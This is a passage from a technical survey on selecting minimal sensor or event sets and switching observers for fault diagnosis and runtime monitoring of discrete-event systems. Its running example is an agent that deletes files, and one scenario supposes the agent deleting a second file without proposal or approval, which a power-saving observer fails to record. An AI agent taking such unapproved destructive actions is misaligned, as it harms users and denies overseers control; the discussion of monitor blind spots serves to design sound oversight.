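Finding a minimum set is NP-complete, so engineers either accept an irreducible set, which they can find with a few tests, or run an exact search, which could take very long but often finishes on the systems they have.

### Deleting events one at a time

Diagnosability is monotone: logging more events can only separate more runs, so a set that fails the paired-copy test has no sufficient subset.

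Removing events one at a time is a quick way to find an irreducible set. The procedure first tests Σ. If Σ fails, no set is sufficient. Otherwise, the procedure removes each event in turn, repeats the test, and puts the event back if the test fails. One pass is enough, because an event that was necessary when tested remains necessary after other events are removed. For forty events, this takes 41 tests, or 41 milliseconds at a millisecond per test, while testing every subset would take almost 35 years.

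As in the five-vertex graph, the result depends on the order of deletion, and it can be far from the minimum. Suppose that a fault leads to one of twenty branches. In each branch, the system emits x and then an event that occurs in no other branch. Nothing happens in the only fault-free run. Logging either x alone or the other twenty events is sufficient. If the procedure tries deleting x first, the test still passes, so it ends with twenty events instead of one. Deleting the most expensive events first doesn't prevent this, because x may cost slightly more than each of the others.

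Jiang, Kumar and Garcia (2003), in *Optimal sensor selection for discrete-event systems with partial observation*, studied the same question for masks. They call a mask optimal if it is irreducible, meaning that every coarser mask loses information the property needs. Even finding such a mask is NP-hard in general. But for properties that a finer mask never breaks, they give two polynomial algorithms. The top-down algorithm starts from the finest mask, where each event has its own label, and makes it coarser, while the bottom-up algorithm starts from the coarsest mask and refines it.

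A simple search of this kind goes through the events one at a time. For each event, it first tries hiding the event, then tries giving it each label already in use. The event keeps a label of its own only if all these attempts fail the test. The i-th event needs at most i tests, so twenty events need at most 210 in total.

Some useful properties are not monotone, including monitorability and, as Jiang, Kumar and Garcia show, "observerness". A mask is an observer if anything the log might show next can follow from every run that fits the log so far. When a set fails the test for such a property, a smaller set may still pass, so a single pass of deletion may stop too early.

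### The smallest set and the cheapest set

*Approximating the Minimal Sensor Selection for Supervisory Control* (Rohloff, Khuller and Kortsarz, 2005) gives an example in which the smallest sufficient set is not the cheapest. The example concerns observability, which means that a controller never has to both allow and forbid an event after the same log. The system first takes α, which the controller must allow. It then makes three moves, choosing β or γ in one, β or λ in another, and γ or λ in the third. It could then take α again, but this time the controller must forbid it.

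The controller must distinguish the start from the point after the system has made its moves. Logging α is enough. Without α, the log must record at least one of the three moves whatever the system chooses. Logging only one of β, γ and λ can't guarantee this. For example, if only λ is logged, the system can choose β, β and γ. Logging any two of them is enough, because those two are the only options for one of the moves.

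With costs of 7 for α, 4 for β, 5 for γ and 2 for λ, the four irreducible sets compare as follows:

| Irreducible set | Number of events | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| {α} | 1 | 7 |
| {β, λ} | 2 | 6 |
| {γ, λ} | 2 | 7 |
| {β, γ} | 2 | 9 |

The smallest set is {α} and the cheapest is {β, λ}. Deletion can end at any of the four sets, depending on the order. Deleting the most expensive events first removes α and then γ, which leaves the cheapest set. But if α cost 5.5, the same rule would still remove it first and end at {β, λ}, which costs 6, although {α} would be cheaper.

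### Cutting coloured edges

Rohloff and colleagues turn the choice of events into a graph problem. Each vertex pairs the system's real state with a state that the controller might estimate it to be in. If the log records an event, both states must change together. If it doesn't, either state can change while the other stays the same. The graph has an edge for each change to only one state, and the edge's colour identifies the event.

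One special vertex represents a conflict, where the controller believes it must allow an event that it really must forbid. Logging an event removes every edge of its colour and changes nothing else. A set of events is therefore sufficient exactly when removing its colours leaves no path from the start to the conflict. (Moves that both sides make together have no colour, because logging can't remove them. Rohloff and colleagues eliminate them by combining vertices.)

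On the dangerous path in the example, the system takes α and then its three further moves while the believed state stays at the start. Removing α cuts the path at its first edge. Each of the next three steps has two parallel edges in different colours, so cutting the path there requires removing both colours of one step.

In an ordinary cut problem, each edge has its own weight, and fast algorithms find the cut with the lowest total weight. Here the weight belongs to a colour, which may appear on many edges in different parts of the graph. A colour whose weight seems too high for cutting one path may still be worth choosing because it also cuts many others.

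The same translation works for diagnosability with a deadline of k steps. The vertices are then the joint states of the recording copy and the fault-free copy, and a conflict is any state where the counter has reached k. The translation also works for diagnosability without a deadline, since any deadline beyond 2·|Q|² steps is equivalent to having none.

### How close a fast method can come

An approximation algorithm with factor r always returns a set that costs at most r times the minimum. Rohloff and colleagues prove that, for a graph with n vertices and any ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves the factor 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) unless NP ⊆ DTIME(n^polylog n). Few computer scientists expect that condition to hold. It means that every problem in NP has an algorithm whose running time is the input size raised to some power of its logarithm. The result holds even when all events cost the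 same.

For n = 1,000,000 and base-2 logarithms, the factor is about 22 when ε = 0.5 and about 28,000 when ε = 0.1. These numbers only give a sense of scale, because the theorem describes how the worst case grows.

The proof uses MIN-REP, a problem about a graph whose vertices are divided into groups. The task is to choose as few vertices as possible so that, for every two groups connected by an edge, at least one edge between them has both ends chosen. Rohloff and colleagues turn each pair of connected groups into a chain that leads from the start to the conflict, with one link for each edge between the two groups. An edge between y and z becomes a link made of two parallel edges, one in y's colour and one in z's. Breaking the chain requires removing both edges of some link, which means choosing both y and z. Each end of the chain has so many parallel edges in different colours that cutting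 there would take too many colours. A small set of colours that cuts every chain is therefore a small solution to MIN-REP, for which the limit on approximation was already known.

These graphs have no loops, so the limit also applies to diagnosability. Each graph can be turned into a system in which the fault occurs first, the system then follows any path through the graph and produces no more events, and the only fault-free run contains no events at all. The fault can go undetected exactly when some path avoids all the logged colours.

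NP-completeness alone would not rule out a good approximation. In the systems from the clique proof, each faulty run contains only two events. An algorithm can repeatedly pick a branch whose log is still empty and log both its events. The picked branches share no events, and a minimum set needs at least one event from each, so the result is at most twice the minimum size. The graphs from MIN-REP are harder because a path can contain many colours, and nothing indicates which of them will also be useful on other paths.

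Rohloff and colleagues do give an approximation algorithm for graphs without parallel edges in the same direction, when all colours cost the same. It works in two stages:

1. While there is a path of at most K edges from start to conflict, choose all its colours and remove their edges. The minimum cut needs at least one colour from each of these paths, and the paths share no colours, so this stage uses at most K times the minimum.
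2. When only longer paths remain, sort the vertices into layers by their distance from the start. With many layers, two neighbouring ones must have few edges between them. Choose the colours of those edges.

The algorithm is of more interest to graph theorists than to engineers because its guarantee is loose and it does not allow parallel edges. With K = |V|^(2/3), where |V| is the number of vertices, the total is at most 2·|V|^(2/3) times the minimum, which is a factor of 200 for 1,000 vertices. If the system has fewer than 200 events, logging all of them gives a better guarantee. Rohloff and colleagues acknowledge that the ban on parallel edges excludes many systems of interest, and their own four-event example has parallel edges.

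### An integer program

An exact method can hand the coloured cut to a general-purpose solver for integer programs. Rohloff and colleagues use one variable x_e for each event, which is 1 if the log includes e, and one variable r_v for each vertex, which must be 1 if a path from the start can still reach v. All variables are 0 or 1. The program is:

- Minimise the sum of c(e)·x_e over all events e.
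- Set r to 1 at the start and to 0 at the conflict.
- For every edge from v to w in the colour of e, require r_w ≥ r_v − x_e.

The last line means if v is reachable and e is not logged, then w is reachable too. The solver must choose enough events to keep the value 1 from spreading to the conflict. An engineer can set an event's weight in the objective to zero if the system logs it anyway, or high enough to rule it out if nobody can observe it.

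Solving integer programs is also NP-hard, but solvers have been improved for decades, and they can return a sufficient set before proving that it is the cheapest. The main drawback is that this program has a constraint for every edge of the joint graph, so it can be very large even with few events.

### Search by counterexample

Another exact method leaves the system model out of the optimisation and uses the pairs of confusable runs that the paired-copy test returns when a set fails. Cimatti, Pecheur and Cavada's *Formal Verification of Diagnosability via Symbolic Model Checking* (2003) used a model checker to find such pairs in a real application and to refine the conditions for diagnosability step by step. These pairs can also guide the choice of events, because every sufficient set must contain an event that occurs in one of the two runs and is missing from the failed set.

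To prove this, suppose two runs show that S fails, and that every event in T that occurs in either run is also in S. Deleting the events outside T from S's log of each run then gives T's log of that run. Since the two runs have the same log on S, they also have the same log on T, so T fails as well.

The search repeats three steps:

1. Find the cheapest set that contains at least one event from every list collected so far. At the beginning there are no lists, so this is the empty set.
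2. Test it. If it passes, stop.
3. If it fails, make a new list of the events outside the set that occur in either of the two confusable runs. If this list is empty, no set is sufficient.

The first set that passes is a minimum set, because every sufficient set contains an event from each list and the search tests the cheapest set that does. The search eventually ends, because a failed set contains no event from the list it produces, so the search never tests that set again.

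For the agent that deletes files, suppose that logging a deletion (d) costs 5, and logging a proposal (p), an approval (a) or a notice (n) costs 1 each. The faulty run is always p d n. If two sets cost the same, assume that the search makes the less lucky choice:

| Set tested | Cost | Fault-free run with the same log | New list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 0 | Nothing has happened yet | p, d, n |
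| {p} | 1 | p | d, n |
| {n} | 1 | p a d n | p, a, d |
| {p, n} | 2 | p a d n | a, d |
| {a, n} | 2 | None | Search ends |

The search tests five of the 16 sets and ends at {a, n}. It never tests a set containing d, because a cheaper candidate is always available.

The search can rule out more sets with each pair by first matching the events that occur in both runs in the same order. If a set contains no unmatched event, the two runs produce the same log. Every sufficient set must therefore contain at least one unmatched event. In the runs p d n and p a d n, the only unmatched event is the approval, a. If the first test uses a fault-free run that has already made its proposal, only d and n are unmatched. The search then tests only the empty set, {n} and {a, n}. In the coloured graph, the unmatched events correspond to the colours on a path that the current cut has missed.

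Step 1 is NP-hard, and in the worst case the number of rounds is exponential. But the optimisation has only one yes-or-no variable per event, however large the model is, and the model is used only in the test. If the method has to stop early, the cost of the latest set it tried is a lower limit on the minimum cost, and deletion quickly gives a sufficient set, whose cost is an upper limit. If the two limits are close, searching further can reduce the cost only slightly.

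In *Counterexample-guided Synthesis of Observation Predicates*, Dimitrova and Finkbeiner use a related approach to build controllers for real-time systems. They start with a limited set of observations and use counterexamples to refine it until it is precise enough, which avoids trying every possible level of detail.

### Aerospace models

In *Symbolic Synthesis of Observability Requirements for Diagnosability*, Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues (2012) developed two algorithms for choosing observations and tested them on models from the aerospace industry. Their framework can rank sufficient sets by cost, irreducibility, and how long a fault may go undetected.

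Bittner's doctoral thesis, *Formal Failure Analyses for Effective Fault Management* (2016), extended this work with benchmark models from collaborations with NASA and Boeing. One approach enumerates candidate observation sets and tests them. The other adds an on-off parameter to the paired system for each possible observation, then uses a symbolic model checker, which represents large sets of states as formulas, to compute the settings that work.

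The enumerative search for a cheapest set solved 1,421 of 1,504 problem instances (94%) within the time and memory limits, and the symbolic method solved 1,224 (81%). When all observations cost the same, the enumerative search solved only 1,181, probably because different costs let it discard more candidates once it has found a sufficient set. A version that looked for minimal sets solved 764, about half.

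### Checking an itinerary

Rahmani, Shell and O'Kane (2021), in *Sensor selection for detecting deviations from a planned itinerary*, asked which sensors can confirm that a robot, person or animal has kept to a declared route. An itinerary is a set of permitted walks through a map. The chosen sensors must never produce the same log for a permitted walk and a forbidden one, so that the log of a completed walk shows whether it was permitted. One sensor can cover several places and produce several events. In one example, a beam sensor covers three doors and detects that someone passed through one of them, but not which one.

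Rahmani and colleagues prove that this problem is also NP-complete and solve it with an integer program. The program has a variable for each sensor and one for each pair of states that two walks with the same log might reach. Its constraints exclude any pair in which only one of the walks has followed the itinerary.

Their first test used the floor plan of a small computer science department with seven possible sensors. The program took less than five seconds for each of six itineraries. One sensor was enough to check that nobody entered a certain room. An itinerary consisting of one exact route had no solution, because another walk produced the same readings even with every sensor on. When they added that other walk to the itinerary, five sensors were enough. So if no observation set is sufficient for a requirement, relaxing the requirement may make it checkable.

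The second test concerned the hypothesis that migrating eagles circle the Caspian Sea. The birds carry trackers that use mobile phone networks, so the researchers would have to buy data service in several countries. The map had 45 cells, and the program could choose among ten services, which together produced 72 events. Building the integer program took 735 seconds, and solving it took another 270. The solver found solutions with ten, nine and eight services after 83, 91 and 176 seconds, and the best solution it found used six.

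Ten services allow only 1,024 combinations, and testing them all at just under a second each would have taken as long as the integer program did. The number of state pairs added more difficulty, since the itinerary automaton had seven states, which makes 315 combined states and almost 100,000 pairs. An integer program is more useful when there are too many sensors to try every combination.

### Petri nets

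Petri nets help with the other obstacle, the number of states. A Petri net describes a system by places that hold tokens and transitions that move them, so ten machines working in parallel need only ten small nets.

Ran, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Codiagnosability Enforcement in Labeled Petri Nets*, consider systems with several monitoring sites, each with its own log, where every fault must be detected by at least one site. Their method keeps a smaller set of representative states instead of listing every reachable one. It then builds a tree of the ways a faulty run could be confused with a fault-free one. If a branch returns to an earlier state after a fault, that fault could stay hidden forever, so the method adds an inequality requiring at least one new sensor or more specific label on that branch. An integer program finds the cheapest way to satisfy all the inequalities.

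Their example is a manufacturing process with 11 transitions and two sites. The tree has 12 problematic branches, and making one more transition visible to one site resolves all of them. The general upper bound on the number of branches exceeds 10^1,398 even for this small example, so it is too loose to be much of a guide to typical systems. However, the method must list every problematic branch before it starts to optimise, whereas search by counterexample produces its lists only as needed. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal sensor selection for diagnosability enforcement of discrete event systems*, likewise make Petri nets diagnosable by choosing new labels for their transitions.

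A different requirement on Petri nets allows a much better approximation. In *Constrained Sensor Selection for Discrete Event Systems Modeled by Petri Nets*, Ru and Hadjicostis require the observer to know the exact state at every moment, given the initial state. Some sensors report a label when a transition fires, and several transitions may share a label. Other sensors count the tokens in a place. The observer can follow the state if any two transitions with the same label change the token count differently in at least one place with a sensor, and every transition without a label also changes at least one of these counts.

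Each place sensor settles some of these conditions, and the chosen sensors must settle all of them. This is the set cover problem. A simple greedy method repeatedly picks the sensor that settles the most remaining conditions, and it uses at most 1 + ln q times the minimum number of sensors, where q is the number of conditions. A net with 100 transitions has at most 5,050 conditions, so the factor is below 10. Ru and Hadjicostis point out that their earlier top-down and bottom-up methods had no such guarantee. The guarantee depends on a short list of conditions that one can write down in advance. But for diagnosability, the conditions come from pairs of whole runs, and there may be exponentially many.

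### Sensors that make mistakes

All these methods assume that a sensor reports every event it covers and never misreads one. *Sensor Configuration Selection for Discrete-Event Systems Under Unreliable Observations* (Lin, Yoo and Garcia, 2010) drops this assumption for a plant model based on a real facility, with 21 possible sensors and 9,504 states. Most of the sensors gave a correct reading 94% of the time. No conclusion drawn from such readings is certain, so the monitor had to estimate how often two kinds of anomaly had occurred. Lin and colleagues looked for a set of sensors that minimises a weighted sum of cost and estimation error, within limits on both.

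A greedy method that adds the sensor with the best immediate effect tends to choose poorly here. When the goal is to minimize cost while keeping the error acceptable, it keeps adding the cheapest sensor and may end up with many poor sensors that together cost more than a few good ones. Lin and colleagues therefore estimate the result of continuing to add copies of the same sensor, assuming that each copy reduces the error by the same proportion.

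Suppose the error has to fall to a tenth of its present value. A sensor that costs 1 and removes 10% of the remaining error would need 22 copies, at a total cost of 22. A sensor that costs 7 and removes 70% would need two, at a total cost of 14. The second sensor is therefore preferred, even though a single copy of the first is cheaper. The copies are used only for this projection, and after each choice the method measures the actual error by simulation.

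In about 12 hours, the method found seven sensors that cut the total cost from 121 to 46. After 100 occurrences of the first anomaly, the estimate would have a 95% probability of being within about 4 of the true number with all the sensors, and within about 8 with the seven. For the second anomaly, this margin would grow only from 5.8 to 6.7.

In *Selecting Observation Platforms for Optimized Anomaly Detectability Under Unreliable Partial Observations*, Lin, Garcia and Yoo (2011) repeated the exercise with a different diagnoser and error measure. The search took about 18 hours and chose the same seven sensors plus one more, at a cost of 49. The average relative error in counting the first anomaly rose from 4.4% with all sensors to 8.6% with these eight. They picked the sensor costs and error rates arbitrarily for the demonstration, so the savings of about 60% don't estimate what the real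 facility would save. The method guarantees only a local optimum, and neither study compared its result with an exact minimum.

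## Switching observation on and off during a run (2007–2023)

The methods so far choose one set of events and log it for the whole run. Many sensors can switch on and off while the system runs, and an event that matters at one stage may be useless at another. Cassez and Tripakis show this with the system for which merging a and b failed, in which a followed by b indicates a fault and b followed by a does not. A fixed observation set must contain both events, because logging only one of them would produce the same single entry for both runs.

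An observer that can switch starts by watching only for a, which occurs in both runs. When a occurs, it watches for b instead. If b follows, the fault has occurred. In the fault-free run, b occurs before a, so the observer misses it and logs only a single a.

This observer never has more than one sensor on, which Cassez and Tripakis say saves half the energy. But it raises the alarm one step later, because it has to wait for *b*, whereas an observer that logs both events can detect the fault as soon as the log begins with *a*.

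Some requirements gain less from switching. One example is the rule that the agent should not delete a file without approval. Right after the agent's proposal, the observer needs two sensors on, for example those for approvals and notices. If it watches only for approval and the agent skips that step, it sees nothing, so nothing prompts a switch. If it watches only for some other event, it sees that event with or without an approval, and by then it is too late to observe the approval. The observer can still switch both sensors off after the first entry, because that entry settles the verdict.

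### Defining and testing a dynamic observer

A dynamic observer is an automaton in which each state s has a label L(s), the set of events to watch for. When an event in L(s) occurs, the observer logs it and moves to its next state. Any other event goes unlogged and leaves the state unchanged. A static observer is a dynamic observer with the same label in every state. The observer in the example has three states, labelled {a}, {b} and the empty set. If a system produces b a a b, this observer logs a b, because the first b and the second a occur while their sensors are off.

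Testing a given observer takes only one more step than testing a fixed set. Cassez and Tripakis combine the model with the observer into a system whose states each pair a system state with an observer state. They rename an event to the silent τ wherever the observer is not watching for it, then run the paired-copy test as before. This works because the observer's state depends only on the log, so two runs with the same log leave it in the same state.

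The combined system has at most |Q|·|S| states, where S is the set of observer states, and the test is quadratic in its size. A model with 100 states and an observer with three give at most 300 combined states and 360,000 joint states in the test. The test is polynomial in the sizes of both the model and the observer, but it can still take a long time if the observer is very large.

### Finding an observer by playing a game

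To find observers that detect every fault within k steps, Cassez and Tripakis set up a game between the observer and the system. The game uses the two copies from the test: a recording copy, which counts the steps since a fault, and a fault-free copy. It repeats these moves:

1. The observer picks a set X of events to watch for.
2. The system moves either copy through events outside X, as often as it likes. The observer sees none of this.
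3. The system may take an event in X if both copies can take it together. The event enters the log, and the observer picks a new set.

The system wins if the recording copy gets k steps past a fault, which gives a conflicting pair of runs, and the observer wins if it prevents this forever.

In the opening example with k = 2, if the observer first picks {b}, the recording copy can take the fault and then a unseen. Both copies can then take b together, which puts the recording copy two steps past the fault, and the system wins. If the observer first picks {a} instead, the fault-free copy can take its b unseen, and then both copies can take a together. The observer then picks {b}, and the system is stuck because the fault-free copy has no b left. With k = 1, the observer would have to begin with {a, b}.

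The observer must choose using only the log, which doesn't show where the two copies are, so Cassez and Tripakis solve the game by replacing each position with the set of all positions that fit the log. They first remove every choice that could let the system win immediately. Then they remove every choice that could lead to a point where no choices remain, and repeat this step until no more choices need to be removed.

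The remaining structure is called the *most permissive observer*. After each log, it lists every set of events that an observer can safely watch next. An observer detects all faults within k steps exactly when it always picks from these lists.

Cassez and Tripakis compute it for their three-run system from the discussion of masks, where a fault is followed by a and then b, and a fault-free run contains only a or only b. At the start, the list contains {a} and {a, b}. It leaves out {b} because a log with a single b would fit both a faulty and a fault-free run. After an a, the list contains the sets that include b. After a b, it contains every set, even the empty one, because only a fault-free run can begin with b.

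The general construction takes doubly exponential time in the number of events. Each position where the system moves includes the set of events that the observer has chosen, and there are 2^|Σ| such sets. The construction then replaces positions with sets of positions, which puts 2^|Σ| in an exponent. With ten states, four events and k = 5, the system can have 11,200 positions to move from, which gives up to 2^11,200 sets of positions, though few of them may arise. For the small system with five states just described, the bound is about two billion states, ignoring constant factors, while the most permissive observer has 11.

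The method also needs a deadline. For a fixed observation set, any deadline beyond 2·|Q|² steps is equivalent to having none, but for a dynamic observer the corresponding number grows with the observer's number of states, which has no limit. In *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers*, Cassez and Tripakis (2010) still list the version without a deadline as unsolved. They also suggest saving space by keeping only the smallest sets on each list, since an observer that watches for more events can always ignore the extra ones.

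### The average cost of an observer

Cassez and Tripakis measure cost by the average number of events that the observer watches for at each step. For a run of n steps, in which the observer is in states s₀, …, sₙ, the cost is

(|L(s₀)| + |L(s₁)| + … + |L(sₙ)|) / (n + 1).

The cost of the observer is the highest such average over all runs of length n, in the limit as n grows. The average covers every step, even silent ones, because a sensor uses power while it waits. If it covered only log entries, an observer that waits for a single a and then switches off would have cost ½ however long it waited.

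For a given observer, the cost depends only on loops in the combined system, because what happens before a loop has no effect on a long-run average. An algorithm by Richard Karp finds the loop with the highest average in polynomial time. For the system where a fault-free run has only a single a or a single b, the averages are:

| What the observer watches for | Faulty run | Only a occurs | Only b occurs | Cost |
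|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b throughout | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a, then b, then nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a and b, then b after an a or nothing after a b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To find the observer with the lowest average cost, Cassez and Tripakis turn the most permissive observer into a mean-payoff game. The observer picks sets of events to watch from the lists, and each watched event adds to the cost at every step. The system picks the run that maximizes the average cost. Zwick and Paterson had proved that every such game has a value, an average that the observer can guarantee not to exceed and the system can guarantee to reach. Both sides also have optimal strategies that depend only on the current position. An optimal observer therefore needs only finitely many states, and its average cost is a rational number.

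In this example the value is 1. After an a, every observer that works must keep watching for b, and in one of the fault-free runs b never occurs.

The cost measures only long-run behavior in the worst case, so the last two observers in the table have the same cost, although one can switch everything off after a lone b. In the opening example, the observer that watches for a and then for b also has cost 1, because in the fault-free run it waits forever for a second b. An observer that starts with both sensors on and switches both off after the first entry has cost 0. Which of these two observers is better depends on whether the system can power two sensors at once.

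The average is more meaningful for a system that repeats its work. Suppose the agent deletes files one after another, each time with a proposal, an approval, a deletion and a notice. Logging approvals and notices throughout means watching for two events at every step. A dynamic observer can wait for a proposal and then watch for approvals and notices. If it sees an approval first, it goes back to waiting for a proposal, and if it sees a notice first, it raises the alarm. In an approved round it watches for two events at one of the four steps and one event at the others, an average of 1.25 per step. No working observer can have a lower average, because it must watch for two events after each proposal and at least one at every other step, or nothing would prompt it to switch again.

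### Policies that are easier to compute

Thorsley and Teneketzis (2007) treated the problem as optimal control in systems whose events have probabilities. They used dynamic programming, which works backwards from later decisions to earlier ones, to find the optimal choice of sensors for each state of the observer's information. (A later section covers policies that minimise the expected number of observations.) Wang, Lafortune and Lin (2008), in *Optimal Sensor Activation in Controlled Discrete Event Systems*, report that this approach must handle a number of information states that is doubly exponential in the length of the longest run for systems without loops, and exponential in the number of system states for systems with loops.

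Wang and colleagues instead look for an irreducible policy, which they call minimal. A *sensor activation policy* normally specifies which sensors should be on after each possible run, but they consider only policies that depend on the system's current state. Such a policy amounts to marking each transition of the model as watched or unwatched.

An observer cannot see the system's state, however, so a policy must also be *feasible*: after two runs with the same log, it must make the same choice for each event that could come next in both. Wang and colleagues prove that, among feasible policies, observing more never makes more runs confusable. This can fail if a policy is infeasible. Suppose it logs a in one run and ignores it in another that has the same log so far. The logs then differ, but only because the policy used information that the observer doesn't have, and observing a in both runs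 would make them equal again.

Their algorithm starts by watching every observable transition and tries to drop them one at a time. Dropping one may force it to drop others to keep the policy feasible. If the result fails the test, the algorithm restores all the transitions dropped in that attempt and never tries to drop the first one again. For 100 states and ten events, their bound on the complexity is about 11 million. The result depends on the order in which transitions are tried, just as it depends on the order when events are deleted from a fixed set. In their example with 11 transitions, one order leaves five watched and another leaves six.

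Basing the decision to observe an event only on the system's state can waste observations, because the observer may know more than the current state reveals. *Dynamic Sensor Activation for Event Diagnosis* (Wang, Lafortune and colleagues, 2009) therefore lets the decision also depend on the last few events. In the paper's example, a system can reach the same state through a fault or through a harmless event *c*, and the next event is *a* in both cases. Under a policy that depends only on the state, the observer must watch for *a* in both cases. If the policy also takes the previous event into account, the observer can skip *a* after *c*, because *c* has already shown that the system took the harmless route. Looking further back can save more observations but takes more computation.

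### Properties of the state estimate

Yin and Lafortune (2015), in *A General Approach for Solving Dynamic Sensor Activation Problems for a Class of Properties*, build a most permissive observer for many kinds of requirement at once. It works for any property that one can check on the state estimate, which is the set of states that the system could be in, given the log. Three examples are:

- Detection within K steps: after adding a step counter to the model, no estimate may contain both a fault-free state and a state K steps past a fault.
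- Prediction: no estimate may contain both a state where the fault can come next and a state from which the system can avoid the fault indefinitely.
- Secrecy: no estimate may consist entirely of secret states.

When the goal is secrecy, effort goes into hiding events rather than observing them, so the designer looks for a policy that shows as much as possible without revealing the secret.

Their structure alternates between two kinds of state. In the first, a state estimate, the observer chooses a set of events to observe. In the second, the estimate is combined with the chosen set, and the next event arrives. The structure needs at most 2^|Q| estimates and 2^|Σs| choices, where Σs is the set of events whose sensors can be switched on and off, so the time to build it is exponential in the number of events instead of doubly exponential. For the model with ten states, four events and a deadline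 of five steps, the step counter raises the number of states to 70, so there are at most 2^74 combinations of an estimate and a choice. That is far fewer than 2^11,200, but still far too many to list.

An irreducible policy is easy to get from the finished structure by choosing, at each estimate, a set with no smaller alternative on the list. Yin and Lafortune show that there may be several such policies and no single smallest one. In their prediction example, one event is always visible and two others have switchable sensors. The visible event is not enough on its own, but switching on either sensor until the first log entry is enough. A policy smaller than both of these would have to leave both sensors off, so it would fail.

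### When reports and commands arrive late

In all these methods, the observer changes its sensors immediately after an event. *Minimization of Sensor Activation in Discrete-Event Systems with Control Delays and Observation Delays* (Hou, Weng and Li, 2023) allows for delays both in the report of an event and in the command that switches a sensor. Each delay has a known upper limit, and reports and commands arrive in the order they were sent.

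Their example is a system that either produces a single a, or produces b, then a fault, then a and b. Without delays, an observer can detect the fault by watching for b and then for a, because only the faulty run contains b followed by a. Now suppose that the fault takes at least one time unit and every other event at least two, while reports take up to one unit and commands up to two. The report of b may arrive after the fault, and the command to watch for a may arrive after a has occurred. The log then contains only b, just as it would if the system had gone no further than b.

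Hou and colleagues call a policy *delay feasible* if it meets the usual feasibility condition and late commands do not change what it observes. Whichever command is in force when an event occurs, the sensor for that event must have the setting the policy specifies. In the example, their algorithm finds a policy that switches on both sensors at the start and keeps the sensor for a on until a has occurred.

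The algorithm drops observations one at a time, as in the work of Wang and colleagues. For fixed delays, its running time is polynomial in the size of the model, but it is exponential in the number of events that can occur during a delay.

With longer delays, little switching may remain. Hou and colleagues also model a production line with two machines, a robot and a conveyor belt that can break down. Reports and commands may each take up to two time units, and each production step takes a minimum of either one or three. The model has six states and four observable events, giving 24 on-off settings. Their policy turns on 11, observing part arrivals at the first machine in all six states and that machine's completions in five. Always observing arrivals at the first machine and starts at the second would also detect the breakdown within two steps, with 12 settings on.

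### Events that nobody recorded

If a sensor is off when an event occurs, the event is not recorded, and switching the sensor on later does not recover it. This doesn't matter if the model is right, because the policy then skips only unnecessary events. But if the model is wrong, the missing events may be the ones that would have revealed the error.

Suppose the agent that deletes one file after another gets approval for one file, deletes it, and then deletes a second file without a new proposal or approval. An observer that always logs both approvals and notices records one approval followed by two notices and raises an alarm. The observer with a cost of 1.25 is waiting for a proposal at that point and records neither notice, so its log can't later be used to check whether the agent deleted a file without approval.

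Logging every event and filtering afterwards is safer when the model is uncertain, the requirement may change, or commands to switch observation may arrive late. It is also practical if detecting an event takes few resources and most of the overhead comes from sending or reading records. A monitor can then apply the same switching policy to the complete log, and an investigator can later examine the events that the policy ignored.

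Filtering events afterwards does not help when sensing itself is the problem. Wang and colleagues mention unmanned aircraft, which may have to fly for hours to take one measurement, and radar stations, which reveal their position when they transmit. A complete record also creates a privacy risk that would not exist if the sensor had been off.

If transmission is the concern, a short local buffer is a useful compromise. The sensors stay on and store recent events in the buffer, and the observer requests only the ones it needs. In the first example by Hou and colleagues, at most three time units pass between b and the arrival of the command to watch for a, so a buffer covering three time units would still contain the a that the switching observer missed.

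## From faults to temporal requirements (2004–2026)

The methods described so far detect faults, which are events marked in the model in advance. Most requirements don't refer to such an event. In *Failure diagnosis of discrete-event systems with linear-time temporal logic specifications*, Jiang and Kumar (2004) specify a failure as the violation of an LTL formula, which they consider easier to write than an automaton for the faulty behaviour.

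The paired-copy test needs little change for a safety requirement, where any violation is definite after finitely many events. An automaton runs alongside the model and sets a flag at the first event after which the requirement can no longer be met, such as a deletion before approval. The test then treats that event as the fault.

Jiang and Kumar's formulas also cover liveness requirements, which say that something must eventually happen, such as "every proposal leads to a notice". Without a model, no finite trace violates this requirement, because the notice may still come. A model can make the violation certain. For example, if a crashed agent never acts again, the requirement fails when the agent crashes after its proposal and before the notice, and the flag can change there. But if the model also allows the agent to retry forever, a run of endless retries violates the requirement even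 though a notice could still have followed at every moment. No log of that run is enough to establish the violation, so no observation set lets a monitor catch every violation. Monitorability is a weaker standard that such requirements may still meet.

### Deciding whether a requirement is monitorable

Bollig applies the definition of monitorability from the first section to a model, a requirement and an observation set together. He proves that an algorithm can decide whether it holds, and the algorithm works as follows:

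1. Combine the model with the requirement. Each state of the combined automaton pairs a system state with a prediction about the whole run, + for "satisfies" or − for "violates". Remove every state from which no infinite run makes the prediction come true.
2. For each log, compute the belief set, which contains all combined states that the system could be in.
3. Build one automaton that accepts a log if every prediction in its belief set is +, and another that accepts if every prediction is −. The first means "known true" and the second "known false".
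4. Run both automata together on the logs that the model can produce. The requirement is monitorable if, from every belief set they can reach, they can still reach one that either automaton accepts.

Negating a formula only swaps the predictions, so the two automata have the same states and moves. A program can therefore build one graph of belief sets and mark the conclusive sets.

Suppose a system has five events and two branches. One branch begins with x and continues with q and r in any order forever. The other begins with y, then a, and then repeats q forever. The requirement is that q occurs infinitely often. After x, no finite sequence of events settles whether the requirement holds, because the system can always stop producing q or resume producing it. After y, the requirement is certain to hold.

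| Events logged | Log so far | Belief set | Verdict | Can a verdict still come? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Empty | Start (+ and −), after x (+ and −), after y (+) | Inconclusive | Yes, if a follows |
| a | a | After a (+) | Satisfied | Already given |
| a and x | Empty | Start (+ and −), after y (+) | Inconclusive | Yes, if a follows |
| a and x | x | After x (+ and −) | Inconclusive | No |
| a and x | a | After a (+) | Satisfied | Already given |

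With a alone, the requirement is monitorable. With a and x, it is not. (The table assumes that the monitor doesn't count steps. If it did, two blanks in a row would reveal the x branch and {a} would fail as well, unless y could repeat any number of times before a.)

### What the test costs

When the log is complete and there is no model, the complexity of deciding whether a requirement can be checked at runtime depends on how the requirement is written. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2015) reports that the problem is PSPACE-complete for a requirement given as a Büchi automaton. For an LTL formula, it reports only that the problem is PSPACE-hard and in EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory.

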